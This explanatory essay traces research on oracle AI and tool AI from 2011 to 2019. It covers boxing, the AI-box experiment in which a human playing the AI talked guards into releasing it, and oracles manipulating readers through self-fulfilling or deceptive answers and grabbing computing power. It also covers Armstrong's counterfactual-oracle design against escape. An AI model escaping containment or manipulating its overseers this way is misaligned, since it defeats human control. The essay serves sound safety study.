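# Why research on oracle AI declined, and whether the argument that tools become agents ended it

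## What is an oracle AI, and what was it for?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can affect the world only by answering questions. Most people who wrote about the idea imagined a system far more capable than any human expert. Someone could ask it for a cure for a disease or a proof of a theorem, but it would have no robot, bank account or internet connection to act on the answer itself. LessWrong, the discussion site that hosted much of the debate, credits the name to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford. From about 2011 to 2019, Bostrom and a few others, most of them at two research institutes, studied whether such a system could be both safe and useful.

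### Showing a route and driving it

A route planner on a phone does something similar within one narrow subject. A driver types in the airport, and the planner compares roads, distances and traffic and suggests a route. The driver may follow it, ask for another that avoids the motorway, or decide not to go. A self-driving car can run much the same calculation, but then it drives the route. In this debate, the car counts as an *agent*, an AI that chooses actions and carries them out without a human approving each one.

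The planner example comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who used Google Maps to explain what he called a *tool*, meaning software that works out and displays options, leaves the action to a human, and has no goal of its own. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) defines tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step. The program calculates which action A would maximise a quantity P, given some data D. A tool then summarises for the user what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, whereas an agent executes A. For the trip to the airport, D is the map and the current traffic, A is a route, and P is something like the shortness of the drive.

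Karnofsky had already written the tool out as a few lines of pseudocode a year earlier, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The exchange appeared as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. In that sketch a prediction function *f* forecasts the outcome of each candidate action *a* from a fixed body of data D, a utility function *u* scores each outcome by what the user asked for, and the program keeps the best action it finds:

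$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; u(f(a, D))$$

The last line of the program reports *a\** to the user. Changing "report" to "execute" turns the planner into the car. Karnofsky found this reassuring, because a programmer who can separate the two steps can choose not to write the dangerous one.

*Boxing* is a separate idea from the oracle. It means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a controlled output channel, such as a single screen on a computer with no network. The word "oracle" describes a system's job, so in principle an oracle need not be boxed. In practice, as Arbital's *Oracle* notes, writers often assumed that oracles were boxed, and sometimes treated the study of one as the study of the other.

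Bostrom placed the oracle in a wider scheme, which Tallinn passed on to Karnofsky in May 2011, before it appeared in print in *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014). An oracle answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly over long periods. The route planner is closest to an oracle. A car that takes its owner to the airport when told to, and then parks, behaves like a genie. A car with a standing instruction to keep the household supplied with transport, which decided for itself when to go out, where, and for whom, would be closer to a sovereign.

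The boundaries between the types are not sharp. *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, records Bostrom's view that the line between genie and sovereign is a fine one. One reader in the comments classed GPS assistants as genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns. More importantly, the notes report that each type could more or less imitate the others. An owner could make a self-driving car from an oracle by asking it every second which way to turn the wheel and passing each answer straight to the steering. Bostrom therefore distinguished the types by how people might try to keep control of them, not by what they could ultimately achieve.

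### What the restriction was supposed to buy

An oracle looked like a way to get some of the benefits of highly capable AI without first fully solving the problem of giving it the right goals. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) started from the premise that nothing obvious stops AI at the human level, and that a much more capable system would have great power to steer the future by whatever goals it had, including flawed ones. Giving such a system the right goals had turned out to be considerably harder than expected. The Singularity Institute, a Californian research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this the problem of "Friendly AI".

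An oracle is attractive because a person stands between its answer and any action. If the planner draws a route through a lake, the driver notices the mistake, but if the car makes the same mistake, its passengers don't find out until they are in the water. The person receiving an answer can compare options, refuse, add a constraint and ask again, or consult somebody else. Karnofsky thought this kind of feedback was important. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% for an all-powerful agent with supposedly Friendly goals, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety beforehand, because complex plans tend to fail when nobody can correct them along the way.

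He also suggested that people could use a general AI in tool mode to think through Friendly AI itself, and to inspect what a proposed set of goals would lead to before installing it in any system that acts. Bostrom allowed that even an oracle whose goals did not match its users' goals might be of some use to them.

How useful an oracle would be is less clear, and the safest versions look the least useful. Arbital gives the example of a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. People might be able to build that safely, but Arbital's contributors could not see how to use it to save the world. A route planner that reported only whether a road to the airport exists would also be of little use.

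### Why an answer can still do harm

An answer has effects because people read it and respond. Suppose the planner also forecasts which petrol stations will run dry. One station has an even chance of running out tonight if the planner says nothing. If the planner announces that it will run out, drivers hurry to fill their tanks and the chance rises to, say, 95%. A prediction that comes true partly because people read it and react is a *self-fulfilling prediction*. If the makers reward the planner for accuracy, and it models drivers well enough to foresee the rush, it gets more reward on average for predicting a shortage than for predicting a normal evening. The planner needs no ill will towards drivers for this to happen. In 2012 one commenter under Karnofsky's essay called this the real danger of oracle AI.

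The human check also weakens as answers get harder to understand. Anyone can spot a lake on a map. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's best-known researcher, gave the example of a system that recommends a DNA sequence on the grounds that the resulting protein will cure cancer (*Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, 2012). People may have no way to confirm this, so whoever decides whether to act on the answer may have to take it on trust. Most questions that anyone would want a superhuman oracle to answer are of this sort.

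Tallinn raised a different worry, about what a system might do before it answers. A powerful system given a very hard question might do better with more computing power, and might acquire more unless something prevents it. In the extreme version Tallinn mentioned, the system converts the whole planet into computing hardware. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) made the same basic point, arguing that finding good answers among all possible ones already takes a powerful process of search and selection, whatever the system does with them afterwards. Karnofsky did not see why this would be dangerous. To him, a function that takes in data and returns a forecast was just a calculation, and computers perform complicated calculations all the time without interfering in anything.

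The two men mostly agreed about misuse. A route planner works as well for a getaway driver as for an ambulance crew, and Karnofsky granted that a general AI of the same type would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He thought a theory of Friendly AI would not help much with this danger, since a greedy or malicious user would not bother with one.

### The quarrel over the word "oracle"

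Much of the 2012 debate was about whether a tool is a kind of oracle, and Karnofsky said it was not. He read the Singularity Institute's discussions as treating an oracle as an unsafe AI in a box, a system with its own utility function that its makers hoped to control by force. In a second version he knew of, the makers design the utility function so carefully that the AI "wishes" to answer helpfully, which he thought was probably as hard as building Friendly AI. His tool was supposed to differ from both because it has no motivations to contain or perfect, and he called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything.

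He had not always distinguished his proposal from an oracle. In the phone call of May 2011 he introduced it as what some people call "Oracle AI", and later that month he told Tallinn that he thought of it as a form of oracle. Yudkowsky put it back in that category, renaming the tool a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". The label mattered because a tool that is a kind of oracle shares the known problems of oracles.

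The distinction between an oracle and a tool raises a real question about what the program scores. In the comments on *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012), one commenter defended Karnofsky's position by arguing, roughly, that an oracle has a lasting goal of answering questions well, so it could gain by influencing which questions people ask it next. A tool only reports which plans would score highly on a measure P, and has no goal of making P high. Another commenter replied that this depends on P. If P takes account of how people will respond to seeing the plan, the program is choosing plans partly for their effect on the people who read them.

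A participant in another thread, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), located the same ambiguity in the prediction function. For the route planner it comes down to two quantities, where "do" marks the event that the program imagines bringing about:

$$E[u \mid do(\text{driver takes route } a)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[u \mid do(\text{screen shows route } a)]$$

A planner that maximises the first finds the fastest road and has no reason to distort what it displays. A planner that maximises the second does better by showing whatever gets the driver to the airport soonest, which may include a nonexistent traffic jam if the driver insists on a slow scenic road. Both planners only display routes, so both would look like tools to the driver.

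So Karnofsky's distinction seems sound for programs of the first type, but calling a program a "tool" does not guarantee that it is of that type. If the system learned its way of scoring from data, its makers may not know which type they have. Asking whether the program "has a goal" doesn't settle much either. A commenter in the reading group's next session, *Superintelligence 16* (2014), pointed out that Google Maps can be described as having the goal of arranging the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route. That goal is harmless because it concerns only what appears on the screen.

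Later writers mostly allowed for both ideas. In Bostrom's book, an oracle can be either a tool without goals or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. *AI safety*, a set of slides by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), lists "Boxed Oracle", "Goalless Oracle" and "Tool AI" as separate proposals. In the formal work, researchers made the more pessimistic assumption that an oracle might well have a goal, and looked for arrangements under which manipulating readers would gain it nothing or be very hard.

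### The main texts, 2011 to 2019

- May to June 2011: Karnofsky and Tallinn discuss a "Google Maps" style of general AI. Karnofsky was at GiveWell; Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, joined the phone call.
- March 2012: Luke Muehlhauser, executive director of the Singularity Institute, posts *A taxonomy of oracle AIs*.
- 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, at FHI, publish the first long study of how to control an oracle.
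- May 2012: Karnofsky, for GiveWell, criticises the Singularity Institute for neglecting tools.
- 2012: Armstrong, at FHI, and Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute, reply.
- 2014: Bostrom, at FHI, compares oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools.
- July 2014: Armstrong, at FHI, posts *Tools want to become agents*.
- 2016: Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, makes the fullest case against tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.
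- 2017: Armstrong, now affiliated with both FHI and MIRI, sets out the counterfactual oracle and the low-bandwidth oracle.
- 2019: Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, an FHI report, argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent.
- July 2019: Armstrong offers $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle.
- October 2019: Abram Demski, at MIRI, publishes *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about self-fulfilling predictions.

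In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that connecting the planner to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn thought it was both easy and tempting, because a trivial extra program would turn the planner into something that acts, and competing groups would be under great pressure not to leave their machines idle while a human decided. If Tallinn was right, research on safe oracles was preparation for systems that nobody would keep as oracles for long. The research did slow down around the point where this list stops, which raises the question of whether the argument that tools become agents ended it.

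## What did the first assessments, from 2011 to 2014, conclude?

There were two main kinds of objection to oracles and tools in the early debate. The technical objection was that nobody knew how to build such a system so that its answers were both safe and useful, which left researchers a problem to work on. The economic objection was that even if somebody could build one, its owners would soon let it act, because waiting for a person is slow and expensive. If this is right, solving the technical problem is hardly worthwhile.

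Four sets of texts shaped the debate: Karnofsky's writings of 2011 and 2012, the FHI paper on controlling oracles, Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, and Bostrom's book. Their arguments are mostly technical. The economic objection was there from the start, but it took up only a few paragraphs in all, and writers often raised it while arguing for something else.

### Would advanced AI be a tool by default?

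Karnofsky thought a tool would be safer than an agent, and that it should be everyone's "default picture" of how general AI would work. His first reason, given in the essay reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that practically all existing software could run as a tool and usually did. Even Watson, the IBM system that acted as an agent of sorts when it spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have listed its best candidate answers with a score beside each. His second reason was that any intelligence, it seemed to him, though he wasn't highly confident, must list possible actions and score them before carrying any of them out. If so, any AI could be made to list and score actions without carrying them out.

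A year earlier he had told Tallinn how such a program might arrive. Computers overtook humans at arithmetic almost as soon as people worked out how to make a machine do it, he said, and they did so without rewriting their own code. If researchers understood how the brain turns data into predictions, they could run the same procedure on better hardware with more data, and so build a superhuman forecaster without having to let it modify itself.

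In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn replied by considering whether this forecaster could improve itself. If it can't foresee the effects of changes to its own code and hardware, it isn't really more powerful than its makers. If it can foresee them and makes the changes, it improves itself repeatedly, which is the scenario the Singularity Institute feared. The remaining possibility is a forecaster that could improve itself but doesn't, either because it has no drive to or because something prevents it. Tallinn considered this unstable because anyone could add the trivial program that makes a planner act. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the forecaster for which data packets to send to the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends them.

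Much of the correspondence that followed was about self-improvement. Karnofsky doubted that a general AI would find it easy to improve its own predictions, because evolution had arrived at the human method through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and a computer would have no such testing ground. Tallinn answered that human cognition is recent, made from unsuitable materials and selected for spreading genes, so a different sort of mind would probably find plenty to improve. He also expected the people building a general AI to use early versions as programmers, since software teams are always short of them. Karnofsky agreed that they would do this wherever it was clearly safe, for instance by asking the system for improvements and then considering them. In 2012 he added that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of self-improvement to produce a better tool, and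 then stop.

Tallinn and Karnofsky eventually put numbers on their disagreement. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as more than 99% confident that the first general AI would be a planner of the Google Maps type, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a general AI of another type. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but was close enough. Tallinn gave the combination a probability below 10% because it joined so many conditions, and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky replied that anyone can rephrase a prediction as a product of indefinitely many conditions, which seems fair. He thought instead that the usefulness of the Singularity Institute's work depended on a long list of doubtful assumptions.

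After the exchange, Karnofsky thought he and Tallinn disagreed much more about philosophy and how people would use such an AI than about computer science. Tallinn's emails don't fully support this. When Karnofsky asked which part of his pseudocode was dangerous, Tallinn named the prediction function, and he later compared it to a rug that hides all the potential problems. Nobody knew what a function that good at prediction would have to contain, or what it might do while running. This is a technical objection, the kind on which the FHI researchers and Yudkowsky spent most of their effort in 2012.

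### Keeping an oracle under control

In *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered the harder case, in which the oracle may have goals of its own. They examined ways to limit what the oracle can do (capability control), shape its goals (motivational control), and check it from outside.

The standard example of capability control is boxing. A box may stop the system from sending signals out, but the text on its screen still reaches a person, who can let the system out. In a series of informal games known as the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky typed the part of the AI while a volunteer played the guard. He reported that he had talked some of the guards into releasing him. He kept the transcripts secret, so outsiders can't judge how he did it, and a volunteer in a game has less at stake than a real guard. Still, a system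 much more persuasive than Yudkowsky would presumably do better. Operators can also reset the oracle to a saved state after every answer, so that it never accumulates knowledge about the person it is talking to. This helps against slow persuasion but not against a single answer that is harmful by itself. The three researchers wanted physical controls on every oracle but did not think these controls were sufficient on their own.

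Motivational control would make the oracle want to stay in its box, but it is hard to define what that means. A running computer gives off heat that leaves the room, and every answer changes what its readers do next. A rule against all outside effects therefore forbids answering, and a rule that permits some effects has to specify which. Even a good definition may not last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarizes Bostrom's later worry that a system's notion of "staying inside the box" could shift as it learns more about the world. If the designers defined the box by its solid walls, and the system comes to describe the world in terms of quantum fields, somebody has to decide where the walls are in those terms. The FHI researchers were still fairly hopeful. They thought a few good ideas might make limits in space and time precise enough to program.

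The operators could check an answer by asking several oracles the same question and comparing their responses, which works if the oracles make unrelated mistakes. But two oracles built in the same way may share a flaw, and if both would gain by misleading people in the same direction, their agreement is very weak evidence that they are right. People can easily check some answers without a second oracle, such as the prime factors of a very large number, but not others, such as advice on monetary policy. The factors are hard to find, but anyone can multiply them together to see whether they are right, so even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful for finding them.

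Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called the whole exercise "generally discouraging", but they also held that making an oracle accurate and keeping it contained are strictly simpler problems than making AI safe in general. Anyone who knew how to build a safe agent could tell it to do nothing except answer questions, whereas a safe oracle doesn't show anyone how to build a safe agent. Researchers can also study an oracle while it is boxed, which they can't do with an agent at large in the world. The two verdicts are compatible, because a problem can be easier than safe general AI and still be too hard. But the relative simplicity was a reason to keep working on oracles, and they recommended that researchers do so.

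### Why "just report the answer" is hard

Answering accurately is harder than it looks, because an oracle has to choose which true statements to report. Suppose a minister asks what would happen if the government halved the tax on petrol. There are billions of true statements about the consequences, most of them about the position of some particular car. To pick a useful handful, the oracle needs a standard of what matters to the minister. An oracle limited to yes-or-no questions avoids this choice, but then the minister has to know which questions to ask.

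Yudkowsky found the same difficulty in the last line of Karnofsky's pseudocode, the one that reports the best action to the user. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he counted four "magical" components in the design, by which he meant parts whose workings nobody had yet described:

- a function that works out what the user wants
- a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions
- a planner that finds a good action without trying all of them
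- a function that explains the result to the user

The planner is the least mysterious of these, because real route planners already have one. Karnofsky's sketch loops through all possible actions, and no real program can do that. Yudkowsky said he would start with a standard method called A* search, or with a faster variant, weighted A*. At each step the program explores from whichever place *n* on the map has the lowest value of

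$$f(n) = g(n) + w \cdot h(n)$$

Here *g(n)* is the length of the best route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h(n)* is an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high. With *w* = 1, the program finds the shortest route. A larger *w* usually speeds up the search, but guarantees only that the route is at most *w* times as long as the shortest. With *w* = 1.5, the program may return a route of up to 30 kilometres when the shortest is 20. Which route within that limit appears on the screen depends on details of the search that the driver knows nothing about.

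That is harmless for a drive to the airport, but Yudkowsky argued that the gap would be far larger for a general planner, so the result would depend on the search method as well as the user's goal. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard good planning is even when scoring is trivial. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by inventing new algorithms and running them on a cluster of computers, so a planner better than humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science research and write its own programs. This is a good argument against Karnofsky's picture of a single prediction procedure copied from the brain. It is a weaker argument that such a planner must modify itself, and Yudkowsky noted that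 the people who solved the Cube had not needed to modify themselves.

Yudkowsky criticized the explaining function more strongly. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but an honest account of its reasons would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. The natural remedy is to give a plan extra credit if the user can understand it, but the program is then also scoring the user's reaction, which creates a different problem. He adapted an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide in despair, which ends the disease at no cost. Nothing in the scoring counts against this reply, because the prediction came true. Scoring only how good the outcome is would again reward deception, as with the planner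 that shows its driver a nonexistent traffic jam.

Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more exact proposal. He supposed that somebody had found a workable approximation of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The program would calculate the best policy and print it in readable form, using a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. People would question the program about the policy's effects, adjust it until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

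Yudkowsky answered that AIXI has nothing for the printing procedure to print. Its hypotheses about the world are arbitrary programs, which matter only for the sensory input they predict next. One might represent the world as atoms and another as a grid of cells switching on and off, and neither has a part labelled "the user's grandmother". A system with a more readable model would still have to decide which effects to mention, because it would never finish listing them all. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection, and a plan to free up computer storage by overwriting everybody's music. If the system's model doesn't include the fact that people value music, it may not list the loss as an effect.

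Karnofsky thought that ordinary software developers had dealt with both problems many times. A printout of Google Maps' internal calculations would mean nothing to him, he said, but the route on the screen tells him what he needs. Yudkowsky replied with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it had recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for that purpose, and said he might look into it. Asking them could have settled this point, unlike most others in the debate.

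Yudkowsky's criticisms show that Karnofsky had left out the difficult parts of his design. They don't show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, because an agent needs the same model of the world, planner and grasp of what its user wants, and it also acts. Yudkowsky didn't really claim otherwise. He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent, so Karnofsky's proposal did not make the Singularity Institute redundant. He admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. He also mentioned that Bostrom viewed oracles much more favourably than he did.

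### Bostrom's comparison

Bostrom set the oracle beside the alternatives in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. He did not think an oracle would be easier to build than other kinds of general AI. Answering any question put in ordinary language requires an understanding of nearly everything people talk about, and a system with that much understanding could probably make out what its users intend as well as what they say. For him the case for oracles was about control, and his main considerations were these:

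| Type | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Boxing applies fully; so do limits on the scope of its ambitions; several oracles can check one another | It gives its operator great power, and little protection against using that power foolishly |
| Genie | It can describe what it is about to do, and work in stages with a review after each | Boxing applies only in part; it must understand intentions better than an oracle; its operator is just as powerful |
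| Sovereign | Once it is running, no operator can misuse it, and its designers can build in protection against foolish use | Boxing does not apply, and the designers must get its goals right the first time |
| Tool | Boxing may apply, depending on the design | A powerful search can meet the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, or make dangerous plans in order to finish the search |

An oracle rewarded for correct answers could still gain by steering its users towards easy questions, or by making the world simpler and so easier to predict. Bostrom saw little point in building a genie and then physically confining it. According to *Superintelligence 15*, he thought anyone planning to do so might be better off building an oracle and asking it for blueprints instead of actions.

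In his entry for sovereigns, Bostrom explains why he doesn't simply rank the types from safest to most dangerous. An oracle that works perfectly still obeys its owner, even if the owner is cruel or foolish. A sovereign with good goals wouldn't have this weakness, but Bostrom thought it would be extremely hard to give it good goals. So the choice depends partly on whether the machine or its owner seems more dangerous.

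Bostrom was less keen on tools than on oracles. He argued that ordinary programs are safe partly because they are weak and partly because programmers work out the solutions themselves and then write them down. A general tool would have to search for solutions that no programmer had thought of. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program had to do this without a capacitor, a component that seemed indispensable. It found a circuit that worked, though at first the researchers could not see how. The circuit was using the tracks on its own board as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. This design met the researchers' request for a regular signal, and the program reached it without any intent to deceive.

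Bostrom expected a far more powerful search to produce worse surprises. He also shared Tallinn's worry that a program might try to acquire more computers during a hard search. He therefore thought that a system built openly as an agent could be more predictable than a supposed tool. If designers keep a system's goals separate from its beliefs, people can at least read the goals and ask what they would lead to. This reverses Karnofsky's argument, but it assumes that designers can keep the two apart. If they can't, an agent takes actions but is no easier to read than a tool.

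### Would anyone wait for a human?

Karnofsky and Tallinn again provide the clearest early exchange on whether people would keep using an oracle or a tool as one, as opposed to whether it would work as intended. Karnofsky accepted Tallinn's point that competing groups would be under pressure not to leave their planners idle, but added that it "doesn't seem very relevant to me". He did not expect several groups to compete for long. He thought the first reckless owner of such a planner would ask it for superweapons and take control of the world, with or without letting it improve itself. That owner would also have good reason to keep it as a planner, because setting it loose would put the owner's own plans at risk.

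So Karnofsky's answer to the economic objection depended on one group winning quickly. If many companies had similar systems for years, the pressure Tallinn described would have time to take effect, and Karnofsky's reply would no longer apply. His 2012 essay didn't solve this problem. Under the heading "Race for power" he considered the claim that people would build agents to get ahead of rival teams. He didn't try to refute it, but said the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents, not more theory of Friendly AI.

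Karnofsky's own plans also had the human gradually stepping back. If a tool needed more data, it would at first suggest how to collect it, and people could drop particular steps of the review once those steps had proved reliable. In the last stage of his AIXI proposal, more automation might likewise be appropriate once the system had produced safe policies often enough. Karnofsky and Tallinn therefore both expected people to remove themselves from the loop, but Karnofsky thought this would happen when they had grounds for confidence, rather than when a competitor did it, as Tallinn expected.

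Several readers of *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* agreed with Tallinn. One listed driverless cars, high-frequency trading, autopilots and guided missiles as cases where speed and ability had already led people to hand over control, and predicted that tools wouldn't remain just tools for long. Another compared agents to the atomic bomb, which people built once they knew it was possible. Someone objected that, as far as anyone knew, no one had built a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed for maximum fallout, but then granted that the comparison was poor, because such a weapon requires vast facilities and political will, while an agent might require only knowing how to write one.

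The FHI researchers also discussed competition. *Thinking inside the box* warns that rival projects may cut corners on safety in order to be first, or that whoever owns the oracle may use its answers to seize power. Both can happen without the oracle becoming an agent. A government could, for example, use the oracle's advice to take over neighbouring countries. These dangers differ from Tallinn's worry about competition and would require different precautions.

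Yudkowsky came closest to the later economic argument in a single paragraph of *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had claimed that software naturally makes suggestions to people, and Yudkowsky replied that most lines of code don't. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice only the software that interacts with them. In general, he wrote, human advice "is either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit". Programs that rely on it, such as chess programs designed to take a human partner's advice, exist mostly where people can still do something that machines can't.

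This is a strong observation about the burden of consulting humans, but Yudkowsky used it only to show that tool AI was not such an obvious idea that the Singularity Institute had been negligent in not discussing it. He did not say that a safe tool would be useless because its owners would convert it into an agent, and his examples would not establish that. People let a car adjust its fuel mix because the decision is small, frequent and easy to test, which is not true of a plan to reorganise the economy. The examples do suggest that as machines get better at a task, fewer decisions are worth interrupting a human for.

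Two other remarks are partly technical and partly economic. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong granted that tools seem very effective for finding a route between towns, but thought an agent would be much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments. Bostrom discussed the hope that people could avoid general AI by writing more ordinary software, and identified programming as the task where this would fail. People would want to automate programming because doing so would bring enormous practical advantages, but a program that writes better programs has the ability that could set off runaway self-improvement.

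Katja Grace gave the fullest 2014 statement of the economic objection in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes on Bostrom's chapter. An AI that waits for consent needs somebody there to give it. Checking in once a day would slow it little, but if a person has to understand every decision about how it uses its own resources, the work could become very slow. Grace thought this loss of efficiency might be small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe and still be large enough for less supervised systems to outcompete supervised ones, especially if the supervision mostly guards against disasters that are unlikely on any given day. She suggested further research on several topics, including which of Bostrom's types of AI would win out if people developed them side by side for similar uses.

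## How do counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles work?

Armstrong kept working on the technical objection. He looked for setups in which even an oracle with bad goals would best achieve its goals by answering the question.

*Three Oracle designs* (Armstrong, 2016) announced a draft with three such arrangements: the Counterfactually Unread Agent, the Verified Selective Agent and the Virtual-world Time-bounded Agent. Armstrong concluded that if people built them slightly wrong, only the time-bounded agent would become unsafe.

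*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, revised 2018) presents two designs. The first is the counterfactual oracle, a new name for the earlier unread agent, and the second is the low-bandwidth oracle.

### An oracle that gains most by getting out

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that the box works perfectly, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. They assumed the worst about everything else. The oracle is as intelligent as anyone can imagine, it gets the highest possible reward if somebody releases it, and at least one answer it could give would lead to its release. That answer might be a bribe, a threat, a show of kindness, or advice whose side effects free the oracle much later. Nobody knew how capable AI would become or how easily its answers could manipulate people, but a design that is safe with the most capable oracle should also be safe with weaker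 ones.

They described this as a very small Markov decision process, a standard model of choice in which each action leads from one state to another and may bring a reward. The oracle starts in a state where someone has just asked it a question, and it picks one output from the list *o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e*. The ordinary outputs, *o₁* to *oₙ*, end the episode. The output *e* frees the oracle and earns the maximum reward, so any oracle that maximises reward picks *e*, whatever the question was.

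When Armstrong announced the first version in *Oracle paper*, he instead described the problem using a standard set-up from cryptography, in which Alice wants her oracle to answer her questions without giving key information to an eavesdropper, Eve. The Markov version makes it easier to see what a designer can change. The counterfactual oracle can still output *e* but gains nothing by it, while the low-bandwidth oracle can't output *e* because it isn't on its list of possible answers.

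### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Suppose the operators always switch the oracle off before they read its answer, and give it no reward. The oracle then has no reason to manipulate them, but it has no reason to be right either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to hide a few answers from people altogether and reward the oracle only for those. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of *F*, some measurable quantity such as a company's share price in three months.
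2. The oracle outputs a prediction *o*.
3. With some small probability, an *erasure event* E happens.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read *o*.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits, looks up the true value of *F* in a source that the operators chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

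In symbols, the reward is

$$R = I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

where *I_E* equals 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and *S* is a formula for grading predictions. To free the oracle, *e* has to reach a reader. But whenever *o* reaches a reader, the oracle has already received its zero and the episode is over. When there is an erasure, *e* is just a bad prediction and gets a bad grade.

This works only if the oracle's reward is *episodic*, meaning that it depends on one question and nothing later. A reader of *Oracle paper* asked why the oracle shouldn't answer every question with *e*, since Alice would read it eventually and the oracle could collect its reward then. Armstrong replied that an oracle with an episodic reward has no interest in what happens after the episode. The reader objected that this assumed the AI would behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward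 function, so in theory they can make it episodic, and they can also train the oracle one episode at a time. The model doesn't address whether training would produce an oracle that cares only about this reward.

### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

The grading formula *S* has to reward the oracle for stating what it actually expects. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula with this property: the average score is highest when *o* equals E(*F*), the expected value of *F*. Armstrong and O'Rourke used a standard recipe for making one. Take any smooth function *g* that curves upwards everywhere (a strictly convex function), write *g′* for its slope, and set

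$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o)$$

Replacing *F* with its expected value *m* gives the average score, which is the height at *m* of the line tangent to the curve *g* at *o*. A curve that bends upwards lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point where they touch. So the average score is *g(m)* when *o* = *m* and lower for any other *o*.

With *g(o)* = *o*², the formula becomes *F*² − (*F* − *o*)². The oracle can't influence *F*² during an erasure, so the designers can drop that term and use the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)².

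If a company is equally likely to make a profit of 4 or 8 when nobody reads the forecast, its expected profit is 6. If the oracle predicts 6, it misses by 2 either way and scores −4. If it predicts 7, it misses by 3 or by 1, and its average score is −(9 + 1)/2 = −5. If it predicts 8, the average is −(16 + 0)/2 = −8. In general, the average score is −4 − (*o* − 6)², so each step away from 6 lowers the average by more than the last.

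If an erasure happens once in a hundred questions, the expected rewards become −0.04 for an answer of 6, −0.05 for 7 and −0.08 for 8, so 6 is still the best answer. All these rewards are below the zero that the oracle gets when there is no erasure, but this doesn't affect its choice because no answer changes the chance of an erasure.

The general derivation has the same steps. The expected reward is

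$$\mathbb{E}(R) = P(E) \cdot \mathbb{E}\big(S(F, o) \mid E\big)$$

The oracle has no control over *P(E)*, so it does best by maximising the second factor. Since *S* is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure. And because nobody reads *o* during an erasure, *o* can't affect that value:

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \quad \text{for every } o$$

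The oracle maximises its reward by answering *o* = E(*F* | E), its estimate of what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

The scoring rule also explains why the 2016 draft rated this design as robust. Suppose the erasure machinery is slightly unreliable, and the oracle assigns a small probability to earning something from a reader. It can then gain by putting a manipulative message into its answer, but doing so reduces its score for accuracy. It loses a millionth of a point by answering 6.001 instead of 6, and a whole point by answering 7. Armstrong argued in *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* that such an oracle would therefore manipulate people only through the last few digits, and that its designers could estimate how far it would go.

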